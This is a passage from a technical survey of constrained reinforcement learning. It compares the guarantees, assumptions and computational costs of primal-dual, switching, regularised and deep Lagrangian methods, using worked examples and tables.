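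- The Fisher matrix is non-degenerate, meaning that its smallest eigenvalue is at least μ_F > 0 for every θ. In the two-action problem F = p(1 − p), so this forbids policies that come arbitrarily close to playing one action all the time. It also fails for any neural network in which some weight has no effect on the output.
- The policy class has a limited error. Let w be the natural-gradient direction for the current policy and price. Averaged over the states and actions of π*, the squared difference between w·∇log π_θ and the composite advantage is at most ε_bias.

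More data cannot reduce ε_bias, because ε_bias depends on what the policy class can express. By the performance difference lemma, the shortfall against π* is an average of advantages over the state-action pairs that π* visits. Replacing these advantages with their fitted values changes the average by at most √ε_bias, which is why the bounds contain a square root.

For average-reward problems with rewards between 0 and 1, take a bound of 1/√T + √ε_bias, with all constants set to 1. It applies to both the reward gap and the violation:

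| Steps T | ε_bias = 0 | ε_bias = 0.0001 | ε_bias = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.101 |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.1001 |

In the last column, 10,000 times as much data improves the bound by less than a tenth. If the threshold is a utility of 0.5 per step, the bound still allows an average of 0.4. Reducing the floor by a factor of ten requires a policy class with a hundredth of the squared error.

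This loss can be real, not just an artifact of the proof. Suppose a one-step problem has two equally likely states. Action A earns 1 only in the first state, and action B earns 1 only in the second. The policy has a single parameter, which sets the same probability of playing A in both states. Every such policy earns 0.5 on average, while π* earns 1. For the policy that plays A half the time, the gradient is zero and the squared error in the third assumption is 1/4. The square root of that error is 1/2, which equals the reward lost.

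An agent can compensate for the violation by aiming at a stricter threshold. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2022) does this with a conservative version of NPG-PD. With a violation floor of 0.1, however, the threshold would have to rise by about 0.1, which works only if some policy exceeds the original threshold by that much.

### CRPO: switching instead of pricing

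Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, remove the dual variable. CRPO stands for constraint-rectified policy optimization. In each iteration, the agent takes these steps:

1. It estimates the expected total of each cost under the current policy.
2. If every estimate is within its limit plus a small tolerance, the agent adds the policy to a list and takes one step that raises the reward.
3. Otherwise, it picks a violated constraint and takes one step that lowers the corresponding cost.

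The primal-dual method returns a policy drawn at random from those it has produced. With natural-gradient steps, both the reward gap and the constraint violation are of order 1/√N, up to approximation errors.

The proof again tracks the policy's distance to π*. Before each cost-reducing step, the current policy's cost exceeds that of π* by at least the tolerance, apart from estimation error, so the step brings the policy closer to π*. Since the initial distance is finite, a tolerance of order 1/√N prevents the agent from spending the whole run on such steps.

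Xu and colleagues pointed out that CRPO's violation shrank faster than the N^{−1/4} rate of NPG-PD with function approximation. The 2022 analysis of NPG-PD has since removed that difference, but CRPO still has a stronger guarantee. Every policy on its list passed the cost test individually, so safe policies do not offset unsafe ones. A policy that exceeds the limit by at most the tolerance can earn at most Y* times the tolerance more reward than π*. A small average reward gap therefore means that most policies on the list are nearly optimal.

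In the two-action problem, with the step size and tolerance both set to 0.01, CRPO raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.5125 in five updates, then alternates between 0.510 and 0.5125. Xu and colleagues attribute such quick corrections to CRPO's immediate switch between objectives, whereas a dual variable takes time to fall after the policy becomes safe again.

### Averages that hide oscillation

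NPG-PD instead alternates between A and B in the same problem, even with exact gradients. For N = 10,000, the theorem sets η₁ to about 1.39 and η₂ to 0.01. The agent plays A almost all the time for about 400 updates while Y climbs from 0 to 2, then B for about 400 updates while Y falls back to 0, and the cycle repeats. The total shortfall never gets much above 200, so the average violation at the end is at most about 0.02, within the theorem's bound of 0.04. But the final policy plays either A or B almost exclusively, depending on when training stops.

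Like the bounds of Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, the averaged bounds hold for a random mixture of the policies, not for the final one. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) noted that intermediate policies in primal-dual training may violate the constraint. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) objects that a mixture requires storing every policy and that any policy drawn from it may violate the constraint badly. Practitioners normally keep only the final network, so a guarantee for the last iterate is closer to what they need.

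### Regularisation and dual descent

Regularisation stops the oscillation, as in the tabular method that Müller, Alatur and colleagues published in 2024. The method adds τ times the policy's entropy to the objective and a penalty of μY²/2 to the dual problem, where Y is the Lagrange multiplier. In the two-action problem, the best policy for each Y then chooses A with log-odds (1 − Y)/τ, and the penalty moves the best Y slightly towards zero.

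In their paper of October 2026, Lu and colleagues start from dual descent, which solves the entropy-regularised problem almost exactly for the current price and then updates the price:

Y_{t+1} = (1 − βμ) Y_t + β (b − V_g(π_t)), kept within a fixed range.

After the last dual update, the agent solves the regularised problem once more to get the policy it will deploy. With exact policy values, the method needs Õ(1/ε²) natural-gradient evaluations to find a single policy whose reward gap and constraint violation are both of order ε.

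Solving the inner problem fully for every Lagrange multiplier is cumbersome, so Lu and colleagues replace the inner solver with a single natural-gradient update. This works because, when β is small, the multiplier and the best policy for it change only slightly at each step, and one update reduces the remaining error enough for the policy to track the best one. The printed argument gives the change in the multiplier as order βμ, but it is of order β, and the step sizes in the theorems are consistent with the larger value.

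The single-update method needs Õ(1/ε⁵) evaluations from an arbitrary start. If the agent first solves the problem accurately for the initial Lagrange multiplier, it needs only Õ(1/ε^{3.5}), because each update roughly squares the error when the policy is close to optimal. With i inner updates per multiplier, the exponent of 1/ε is 2 + 3/2^i, which is 2.75 for i = 2 and about 2.4 for i = 3.

In the two-action problem, with τ, μ and β all equal to 0.01, the dual variable Y reaches its final value of almost 1 after a little over 200 updates. The policy then keeps choosing A with probability 51%, which violates the constraint by 0.01 because of the bias introduced by the penalty on Y.

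Lu and colleagues criticise the assumptions behind earlier last-iterate results. Many of these results assume coverage, meaning that the agent starts in every state with positive probability. For the robot with a billion states, the smallest such probability is at most one in a billion. Other results have constants that may be unbounded, or require a non-degenerate Fisher matrix, which Lu and colleagues note is false for log-linear policies. By their count, the 2024 method of Müller, Alatur and colleagues avoids the coverage assumption but needs on the order of 1/ε^{10} evaluations, and it applies only to finite-horizon problems.

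Their own extension to log-linear policies keeps the 1/ε^{3.5} rate without a coverage assumption. It fits action values at no more than d(d + 1)/2 state-action pairs whose features represent all the others. An agent that learns from samples would have to start trajectories at those pairs, which usually requires a simulator. The linear fit's error at every pair must also be of order ε⁴ or smaller, where ε⁴ is 0.0001 for ε = 0.1.

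Lu and colleagues compare this with a 2023 method that requires ε_bias to be of order ε⁸. But ε_bias usually denotes a mean squared error in that line of work. If it does in the 2023 method, ε⁸ corresponds to a typical error of order ε⁴, and the new condition is no weaker than the old one.

### Deterministic policies

Engineers often want a controller that always responds to the same state in the same way. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, train a noisy policy and switch off the noise before deployment. The noise can affect either each action or the parameters of the controller. Their algorithm, C-PG, handles continuous states and actions and several constraints. It adds a quadratic penalty with weight ω on the dual variables, which makes the problem equivalent to minimising

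expected cost of the task + (1/(2ω)) · Σ_i ( [J_i − b_i]₊ )²,

where J_i is the expected total of the i-th constrained cost and b_i its limit.

Montenegro and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges to the optimal deterministic policy under gradient domination, roughly the condition that a policy with a small gradient must be close to optimal. This assumption rules out the bad local optima that make policy search difficult. An earlier method, D-PGPD, learns a deterministic policy directly, but they give its sample complexity as 1/ε^{18}, or 10^{18} for ε = 0.1. D-PGPD also relies entirely on randomness in the environment for exploration.

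Giving up randomisation can substantially reduce reward, as in the two-action problem, where the only safe deterministic policy has zero reward. The loss tends to be smaller when actions are continuous and the agent can choose an intermediate value.

### A neural critic for average-reward problems

In an actor-critic method, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a separate model that estimates the action values used in the policy's gradient. For average-reward CMDPs with general policies, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) presents a bound of Õ(T^{4/5}) on regret and violation, so the average error shrinks as T^{−1/5}. Later work with neural critics reached T^{−1/4}, and Naskar and Aggarwal improved this to T^{−1/2} in July 2026.

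They had to reduce the critic's bias without training it for long after every policy update. Their solution is multilevel Monte Carlo, which combines a short training run with an occasional long one. Let Q_h be the critic after h training steps. The agent always computes Q_{h₀} for a small h₀. It also draws a level j with probability 2^{−j}, and if h₀2^j does not exceed a maximum, it uses

Q_{h₀} + 2^j ( Q_{h₀2^j} − Q_{h₀2^{j−1}} ).

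The factor 2^j cancels the probability of drawing level j, so in expectation the differences add up to the longest run minus the shortest. The estimate therefore has the same bias as the longest run. When T is one million and the maximum is also T, the formulas give h₀ = 56 and 14 levels. The longest run has about 918,000 training steps, but the average is only 784.

The agent applies the same technique to the length of the trajectories in each training step. This removes the bias from correlated samples without requiring the agent to know how quickly the environment mixes.

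The analysis of the network relies on the neural tangent kernel, a theory of very wide networks whose weights stay close to their initial values ζ₀. In this regime, the network is almost equal to its linear approximation,

Q(x, a; ζ) ≈ Q(x, a; ζ₀) + (ζ − ζ₀)·∇Q(x, a; ζ₀).

The critic thus behaves like a linear model whose features, the gradients at ζ₀, are random and fixed. The averaged reward gap and violation satisfy

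gap, violation ≤ Õ( 1/√T + √ε_bias + √ε_app ),

where ε_app bounds the mean squared error of the best linearised critic. The result holds in expectation over the samples and with high probability over the initial weights.

The theorem sets the width of the network equal to the longest training run, which is of order T. For a million steps, a critic with two hidden layers would have about a trillion weights between those layers. Naskar and Aggarwal count sampled transitions and explicitly exclude neural-network computation and memory. Because of the linearisation, the theorem also does not cover critics that learn useful features during training. It requires the environment to be ergodic under every stationary policy, so it does not apply to the two-state problem with no optimal stationary policy.

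The following rates omit constants, logarithms, dependence on 1/(1 − γ) and approximation errors. Only rows with the same unit are directly comparable.

| Method | Cost of reaching error ε | For ε = 0.01 | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD, general policies (2020) | 1/ε⁶ trajectories | 10¹² | Average over all policies |
| NPG-PD, general policies (2022) | 1/ε⁴ trajectories | 10⁸ | Average over all policies |
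| CRPO (2020) | 1/ε² updates | 10⁴ | Random policy that passed the cost test |
| Accelerated natural gradient (2024) | 1/ε² samples | 10⁴ | Reward gap and violation up to ε |
| D-PGPD, deterministic | 1/ε^{18} samples | 10³⁶ | Final policy |
| Dual descent, full inner solution (October 2026) | 1/ε² gradient evaluations | 10⁴ | Final policy |
| Dual descent, one inner update (October 2026) | 1/ε^{3.5} gradient evaluations | 10⁷ | Final policy |
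| Neural actor-critic, average reward (July 2026) | 1/ε² steps | 10⁴ | Average over all policies |

### Exploration and safety during training

None of these methods directs the agent towards unfamiliar states, as LSVI-UCB does with its bonuses. Ding and colleagues describe their work on NPG-PD as concerning the optimisation landscape, in contrast to research on optimistic exploration. Suppose an agent must choose correctly between two actions 30 times in a row to reach the only reward, and any mistake returns it to the start. A policy that initially chooses at random succeeds about once in a billion attempts, and until the first success its gradient estimates contain no signal for improving it.

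The theorems do not contradict this, because some assume an exploratory starting distribution or a simulator, which lets the agent start near the reward, and the others have constants that become enormous in such a problem. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* cites an online actor-critic method by Zeng, Doan and Romberg that needs no simulator, but its sample complexity is 1/ε⁶.

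The methods also do not limit how far each policy may violate the constraint during training. NPG-PD limits only soft violation. CRPO excludes unsafe policies from its output, but the agent must still run them to estimate their costs. If the agent starts with a 99.3% probability of playing A and uses a step size of 0.01, it needs about 500 updates before any policy passes the test. Last-iterate guarantees cover only the final policy. In the run of the regularised method that settled at 51%, the agent played A almost exclusively for most of the first 200 updates, with a total violation of about 100.

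## What the results assume and what they cost to compute

The policy-gradient theorems cover almost any policy class but assume that the agent reaches the states that matter. Each of the other families has its own tradeoff. In the table below, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and the rates omit constants and logarithms.

| Method | Model | Safety standard | Prior knowledge beyond the model | Regret | Computation per episode |
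|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPDOP (2020) | Linear mixture | Soft violation | ρ | dH³√K | Integrals over next states |
| PD-POWERS (2026) | Linear mixture, changing rewards | Soft violation | Utility function | dH^{3/2}√K for large d | About H integrals over next states |
| Soft-max value iteration (2022) | Linear MDP | Soft violation | ρ | √(d³H⁴K) | d²AHK |
| FTRL with exponential price (2026) | Linear MDP, changing losses and costs | Hard violation | None, but full feedback after each episode | √(d³H⁴K) for large K and d ≥ √H | d²AHK |
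| OPSE-LCMDP (2025) | Linear MDP | Every episode | Safe policy, reward and utility functions | √(d⁵H⁸K)/ρ | Polynomial, independent of S |
| SLUCB-QVI (2021) | Linear MDP | Every step | Safe action in each state, with its cost | √(d³H⁶K)/Δ | Search over certified actions, possibly intractable |
| REP-PD-TEG (2026) | Low-rank MDP, unknown features | Soft violation | ρ, finite list of candidate models | K^{3/4} for executed policies | Exact model fitting and planning |
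| SOOPER (2026) | Kernel dynamics | Every episode | Safe policy, norm bound, Lipschitz constants | Γ^{7/2}√K | Policy optimisation in the learned model |
| PD-LSCVI-UCB (2026) | Linear MDP without resets | Soft violation | ρ, spans | T^{2/3} | Scan of all S states at every step of a block |
| NPG-PD (2022) | General policy class | Soft violation | Exploratory starting distribution | Error ε after 1/ε⁴ trajectories, plus a floor | One regression per update |

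With resets and known linear features, regret grows as √K under every safety standard, but the standards require different prior knowledge. An agent that may violate the constraint early on can learn from its violations, so the most it needs to know in advance is the value of ρ. An agent that must be safe from the first episode must know a safe policy in advance, and SLUCB-QVI must know a safe action in every state.

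Moving from soft to hard violation adds nothing to the main term of the regret bound, which is the same for the two methods whose computation scales as d²AHK. Guaranteeing safety in every episode does increase the bound, by a factor of dH²/ρ for OPSE-LCMDP. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) proves that in tabular problems, any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than √K must have regret that depends on ρ.

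The exponents get worse when the agent has to take random actions to learn its features, or when it can't reset. The computational requirements in the last column follow a less regular pattern. Outside episodic linear MDPs, most methods use a procedure for part of the computation whose running time may depend on S or that has no known efficient version.

### When the bounds become informative

A regret bound of C√K falls below the trivial bound HK, and so becomes informative, only when K > C²/H². For d = H = 10, leaving out constants, logarithms and ρ, the main terms give

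- OPDOP: K > d²H⁴ = 1,000,000;
- soft-max value iteration: K > d³H² = 100,000;
- PD-POWERS: K > d²H = 1,000.

The last figure is misleading. The condition K ≥ d³H³ in the theorem of Yu and colleagues already requires 1,000,000 episodes, and with only ten features their main term would dominate only for a margin of about 18, which is more than H. The terms that contain ρ therefore decide when the bound becomes informative:

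| Bound | Main term, without ρ | ρ = 5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPDOP | 1,000,000 | 42,000 | 90,000 | 104 million |
| Soft-max value iteration | 100,000 | 101,000 | 106,000 | 173,000 |
| PD-POWERS | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 101 million | 1 trillion |
| OPSE-LCMDP | 100 billion | 4 billion | 100 billion | 10 trillion |
| FTRL with exponential price | 100,000 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |

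OPDOP needs fewer episodes at ρ = 5 than its main term implies because the published dH³√K rounds up two smaller terms that the table keeps separate. The number of episodes required grows with the square of C, so a term containing 1/ρ², as in PD-POWERS, makes it grow as 1/ρ⁴. A margin ten times smaller then requires 10,000 times as many episodes. The FTRL bound in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* doesn't contain ρ, and its additive term d³H⁴ accounts for most of the 1.5 million episodes.

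The number of episodes required also grows with the square of the constants, which are not small. For PD-POWERS, the coefficient of the exploration bonus appears in the rate as √d, or about 3.2. Under the printed formula, with a parameter norm of at most 1 and δ = 0.01, the coefficient after 1,000 episodes is about 380. That is about 120 times as large, which alone turns the 1,000 episodes into 14 million. An algorithm may learn long before its bound becomes informative, and PD-POWERS beat its baselines within 2,000 episodes, but the theorem does not explain that success.

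### Can anyone check the features?

A practitioner can test a linear MDP model but cannot confirm it. If the model is right, the expected value of any fixed function V at the next state is linear in the features φ(x, a). So one can choose some functions V, regress V(x′) on φ(x, a), and conclude that the features are wrong if a more flexible regression predicts new data better. Jin and colleagues observe that their proof needs this linearity only for the value functions that the algorithm can produce, so those are the natural ones to test.

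Passing a test shows only that the linear model fits the states in the data, but the theorems assume it holds for every state-action pair. The modelling error ζ is the largest error over all pairs, so it is large if the model is badly wrong about even one of the 30-sensor robot's four billion pairs, such as one where the robot tips over.

Realisability is even harder to check, because the optimal value function that the class must contain is unknown. Jin and colleagues, in their work on the Bellman eluder dimension, write that most of the structural assumptions in earlier theory rarely hold in practical applications. Prediction error on single transitions is not enough to establish realisability either, because it mixes misfit with noise. Suppose a candidate function predicts ½. The mean squared error is ¼ both when the target is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that ½ is the correct mean,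 and when the target is always 1, so that ½ is wrong. To tell these cases apart, the agent has to see the same state and action more than once, or assume that a rich enough class of functions contains the true conditional mean.

### Models that are slightly wrong

LSVI-UCB tolerates a small modelling error if the agent knows a bound on it. Jin and colleagues change the bonus coefficient in episode k to order

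(d + ζ√(kd)) H.

The first part covers noise and the second covers bias. The second part has to grow with k because more data don't remove bias. For ζ = 0.01 and ten features, it overtakes the first after about 100,000 episodes.

For d = H = 10, the extra loss of order ζdH² per episode is 1000ζ, while an episode's total reward is at most 10. The guarantee is therefore uninformative unless the linear model approximates every transition distribution to within 1% in total variation distance, which is the largest error in the probability of any event. Limiting the loss to a tenth of the maximum reward requires an error below 0.1%.

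This theorem covers only reward. The theorems for PD-POWERS, soft-max value iteration, OPSE-LCMDP and the FTRL method add a constraint but assume an exactly linear model. Policy-gradient theorems allow for approximation error under a constraint by including the floor that depends on the policy class. Kernel methods have a similar problem when their norm bound is too small.

In a constrained version, an error of ζ in the transition probabilities can change the expected future utility by up to ζH at each step, so the nearest linear model can misjudge a policy's utility over an episode by order ζH². With H = 10 and ζ = 0.01, ζH² is 1. A safety test would need an extra allowance of this size, and an agent whose best policy exceeds the threshold by less than the allowance could never certify any policy as safe.

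### Can anyone check the margin?

The Slater margin is the easiest assumption to check if someone already has a strictly safe policy, because they can run it and average the utility. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n episodes is within e of the true value with 99% probability when n is at least about 2.65H²/e². For H = 10, this takes about 1,060 episodes for e = 0.5 and 106,000 for e = 0.05. Without such a policy, finding one is a separate learning problem.

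Methods that use ρ to cap the dual variable can keep violating the constraint if ρ is overestimated. Take a one-step problem with threshold 0.5, in which action A has reward 1 and utility 0.4, and action B has reward 0 and utility 0.6. The true margin ρ is 0.1 and the optimal dual variable is Y* = 5, which is below the cap of 2H/ρ = 20. If the designer assumes ρ = 0.5, the cap falls to 4. At that cap, A is worth 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6 and B only 2.4, and the agent prefers A at every smaller value too. Its utility is therefore 0.1 below the threshold in almost every episode.

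Underestimating ρ loosens the bounds without invalidating them, so guessing too low is safer than guessing too high. PD-POWERS and the FTRL method don't need an estimate of ρ. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) also reports regret and hard violation of order √K for stochastic constraints when no policy is strictly safe. It compares this with earlier bounds of order min{√K/ρ², K^{3/4}}. With ρ = 0.1 and ignoring constants, K^{3/4} is the smaller term for the first 100 million episodes, so the bound that grows faster with K can still be the tighter one for any realistic run.

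### What happens when episodes start elsewhere

The regret guarantee for LSVI-UCB holds even if an adversary picks a new starting state before every episode, because without a constraint one policy is optimal from every state. With a constraint on the expected total, there may be no such policy, which is why the CMDP theorems assume a fixed starting state x₁.

A random starting state is harmless if its distribution never changes, because one can add an artificial first step that draws the state, which makes the episode slightly longer. Problems arise if the distribution shifts after training.

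The best action in one state can depend on what happens in episodes that never visit it. Suppose state 1 has the original actions A (reward 1, utility 0) and B (reward 0, utility 1), the utility threshold is 0.5, and every training episode starts in state 1. The best policy then mixes A and B equally. After deployment, half the episodes start in state 2, where every action has reward 0 and utility u. If u = 1, the trained policy has expected utility 0.75 and expected reward 0.25, but always playing A in state 1 would also meet the constraint and would raise the expected reward to 0.5. If u = 0, the trained policy's expected utility is only 0.25, which violates the constraint, and the only way to meet it is to always play B in state 1.

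Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, bound the best achievable reward V*(β) under a new starting distribution β without solving the problem again. Their tightest bound uses the old price Y. Let W(x) be the highest expected total of r + Yg from state x. Then

V*(β) ≤ E_{x∼β}[ W(x) ] − Yb.

This holds because any Lagrange multiplier gives an upper bound on the constrained optimum, and the old multiplier is still valid. In the example, Y = 1, W(1) = 1 and W(2) = u, so the bound is u/2, which equals the constrained optimum in both cases (0.5 for u = 1 and 0 for u = 0). If the trained policy achieves 0.25 against a bound of 0.5, an engineer knows that retraining might improve it.

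Their second bound treats the new distribution as a perturbation of a linear program. It also gives a lower limit on V*(β), but in their numerical comparison it was looser, by up to about two orders of magnitude. The third bound, which was the loosest, uses the concavity of V* in β and requires solving S + 1 separate CMDPs. Tercan and Ozay also use the bounds to find the starting distributions under which an existing policy stays close to optimal.

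The analysis assumes finite CMDPs with known dynamics. The inequality would still hold in larger problems, because any overestimate of W keeps it valid and optimistic value iteration produces such overestimates. But it would not establish whether the old policy is still safe, which requires estimating that policy's utility from the new starting states.

### Three computational obstacles

Regret bounds depend on the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, but a brute-force search has to check every candidate. With ten weights per step, ten steps and a grid with resolution 0.01 in the unit ball, the standard covering bound allows for about 10²³⁰ combinations. The natural logarithm of this number is only 530, so a modest amount of data can rule out the wrong candidates even though no computer can list them all.

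A more efficient search would need structure such as convexity, but the set of plausible candidates is often not convex. In the optimisation problem for average reward, the set is not convex because the problem multiplies unknown weights by unknown action probabilities. For example, w = 1, p = 1 and w = 2, p = ½ both satisfy the condition wp = 1, but at the point halfway between them wp = 1.125. An algorithm that moves gradually from one solution towards a better one can therefore leave the set on the way. GOLF's search for the most promising function in its confidence set has no known efficient solution in general either.

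Large state spaces are another obstacle, because PD-LSCVI-UCB scans every state. For the 30-sensor robot and a million ten-step episodes, the integrals in PD-POWERS amount to ten million sums over a billion states, unless the features make the integrals easy to compute. The FTRL method avoids both the scan and the sums, but its total running time grows as d²AHK². With ten features, four actions and the 1.5 million episodes after which its bound becomes informative, that is about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations. A processor that performs ten billion operations per second would take about ten days, which is feasible, but the time quadruples whenever the number of episodes doubles.

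The number of actions, A, has little effect on the regret bound because it enters through its logarithm, but the running time of soft-max policies is proportional to A because they need the composite value of every action to normalise the probabilities. A robot with ten joints and five torque settings for each has about 9.8 million possible actions, while the logarithm of that number is only 16. With continuous actions, the normalising sum becomes an integral. Greedy methods would instead have to maximise the estimated value plus an elliptical bonus. The bonus is a convex function of the features, and maximising a convex function is NP-hard in general, even over a polytope.

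### Problems that few samples can solve but no fast algorithm can

One might hope that better algorithms will eventually remove the first obstacle. For some problem classes this is very unlikely. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, study unconstrained problems with

- deterministic transitions and random rewards;
- two actions;
- a horizon proportional to d;
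- optimal values V* and Q* that are both linear in d known features.

The agent may query the reward, next state and features of any state and action. Polynomially many samples in d are enough to find a good policy, but Kane and colleagues prove that no randomised algorithm can find a policy within ¼ of the optimum in time polynomial in d unless NP = RP. RP contains the yes-or-no problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve without ever wrongly answering yes, and most computer scientists believe it is smaller than NP.

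The proof encodes a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, as an environment. The puzzle is to set true-or-false variables so that every three-variable clause in a list holds. Each state of the environment is an assignment of all the variables. The environment presents a clause that fails, and the agent chooses which of the clause's variables to flip. (This gives three actions, and splitting each choice into two steps reduces them to two.) The agent gets a large reward if it reaches a solution. Otherwise, its chance of a reward is so small that a fast algorithm will almost certainly see only zeros. So an agent that earned a high reward quickly would have solved the puzzle.

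The noise in the rewards is essential, because if the rewards were deterministic and the other assumptions stayed the same, an existing algorithm would solve the problem in time proportional to dH.

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) strengthened the result in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, for three actions and a target within ⅛ of the optimum. They assume the randomised exponential time hypothesis, which states that for some c > 0 no randomised algorithm decides 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^{cv}. The running time must then grow at least as fast as the exponential of min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/4}), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Known algorithms take the exponential of min(d, √H). The lower bound matters mainly for how the running time grows, since at d = H = 10,000 the fourth root is 10 and e¹⁰ is only about 22,000.

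These theorems also apply to constrained problems. If every action has a utility of 1 and the threshold is 0, every policy is safe with the largest possible margin, H, and the constrained problem is identical to the unconstrained one. So a known safe policy or a large ρ cannot make the class easier in general.

A more recent hardness result covers a setting closer to that of the constrained algorithms. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) considers features that represent the action values of every policy in a given class, not just the best one. For a class of greedy policies, finding a policy within 0.05 of the optimum is still NP-hard. The paper proves a similar result for soft-max policies under the randomised exponential time hypothesis. Using soft-max policies, as many methods for linear CMDPs do, therefore does not by itself make a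 problem tractable.

### How the efficient constrained algorithms avoid the problem

Linear transitions keep the Bellman update linear even for the agent's inaccurate intermediate estimates, so the agent needs only one regression per step and doesn't have to search over complete value functions. In the puzzle environments, only the optimal values have to be linear, so the regression at one step may fail on the estimates from the next step.

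Soft-max value iteration, the FTRL method and OPSE-LCMDP all replace the global search with regression, and they only have to adjust a single Lagrange multiplier to handle the constraint. OPDOP and PD-POWERS also use regression, but they still have to compute integrals over next states.

The other methods avoid the search, but they have weaker bounds or rely on further conditions. PD-LSCVI-UCB has a T^{2/3} bound, compared with √T for the intractable method. Policy-gradient methods rely on the starting distribution for exploration, and SOOPER's regret theorem depends on how well a standard reinforcement learning method solves the problem inside the learned model.

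## Do the guarantees reach deep safe reinforcement learning?

The usual way to train a neural network under a constraint is PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this requires only small code changes. PPO-Lagrangian became a standard baseline through Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei published in 2019. Almost every part of it departs from the theory, but the departures do more harm to the reward than to the cost.

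### One training run

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO-Lagrangian for 35 million steps on each of eight tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym. The agent has a policy network and two critics, one that predicts future reward and one that predicts future cost. Each network has two hidden layers of 512 units. A run consists of 1,750 rounds, and each round has five steps:

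1. The agent follows its current policy for 20,000 steps and records C̄, the average total cost per episode.
2. It updates the multiplier to max{0, Y + η(C̄ − b)}, with η = 0.035 and, in the main experiments, b = 25.
3. It uses the critics to estimate the advantages A_r and A_c of each recorded action and combines them into A = (A_r − Y·A_c)/(1 + Y).
4. It adjusts the policy's weights to increase the average of min{qA, clip(q, 0.8, 1.2)·A}, where q is the new probability of the recorded action divided by the old one.
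5. It trains the critics on the recorded rewards and costs.

The clip function in step 4 replaces any q below 0.8 with 0.8 and any q above 1.2 with 1.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, making it even more likely no longer increases the objective, so the policy changes gradually.

### The run against the theory

Regret bounds for linear models require a fixed feature map φ. In a neural network, the last hidden layer corresponds to φ, and every update changes it. The matrix Λ sums φφᵀ over past visits, so once φ has changed, Λ no longer measures how much the agent has learned about a state. The elliptical potential lemma then no longer limits how often the agent can be highly uncertain about new data. Very wide networks keep their features almost fixed, but the neural actor-critic theorem of Naskar and Aggarwal would require a width on the order of 35 million for a run of this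 length.

Like other policy-gradient methods, PPO-Lagrangian also has no optimism bonus and explores only through the randomness in its policy.

The critics are approximate, and they use a discount factor of 0.99, so a cost 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its full value in the policy update, while the multiplier responds to the undiscounted total. Policy-gradient theory accounts for critic errors with an error floor, but nobody can compute this floor in practice because it is an average over the states that the unknown optimal policy visits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) found that bias in the cost critic prevented an agent that learned from images from reaching safe policies when the critic also set the multiplier. Updating the multiplier from measured cost, as PPO-Lagrangian does, solved the problem. *SafeDreamer* (2023)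 also attributes the weak results of Lagrangian methods at low cost limits to inaccurate critics.

The theorems set the multiplier's step size and cap from the run length and the Slater margin, whereas engineers tune them. For γ = 0.99 and 1,750 updates, the NPG-PD theorem gives a step size of about 0.0002, roughly 150 times smaller than 0.035, although the two methods scale rewards and costs differently. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for a safe reinforcement learning library, gives an update with no upper cap. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the multiplier at the largest tested value that keeps the reward above 75% of its level without a multiplier. These caps range from 1 to 30 across tasks.

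Some implementations change the multiplier's update rule. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Early in the run, the multiplier therefore rises by about 0.035 per update whether the cost is 1 or 100 above the limit.

Finally, benchmarks usually test the final network, which the NPG-PD theorem does not cover. Some tests also switch off the policy's randomness, as *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) does. Training never used the cost of the resulting deterministic policy to update the multiplier.

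### What the multiplier guarantees by itself

One argument from the theory survives nearly all these changes. Since the update in step 2 can only raise a negative result to zero, the new multiplier is always at least Y + η(C̄ − b). Adding this up over N rounds gives

average of C̄ over the run ≤ b + (Y_end − Y_start)/(ηN).

The proof of the violation bound for PD-POWERS uses the same step, then shows that the multiplier Y stays small. In a deep learning run, one can read off the final value of Y instead. If Y rises from 1 to 10 over 1,750 rounds with η = 0.035, the average cost is at most about 25.15.

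This inequality doesn't require good features, accurate critics or a Slater margin. If the agent never learns to reduce its cost, Y keeps growing and the bound becomes useless. Even a good bound limits only soft violation during training and provides no guarantee for the reward or the final policy. The inequality also requires the plain multiplier update, because the multiplier no longer tracks the total violation when it is updated with Adam or reaches a cap.

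### One idealised update of CPO

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) bounds the cost after every single update. The proof compares a new policy π with the current policy π_k:

V_c(π) − V_c(π_k) ≤ E[A_c(x, a)]/(1 − γ) + 2γε_c E[D(x)]/(1 − γ)².

Both averages are over states that π_k visits, with actions drawn from π. D(x) is the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in state x. ε_c is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of π's actions.

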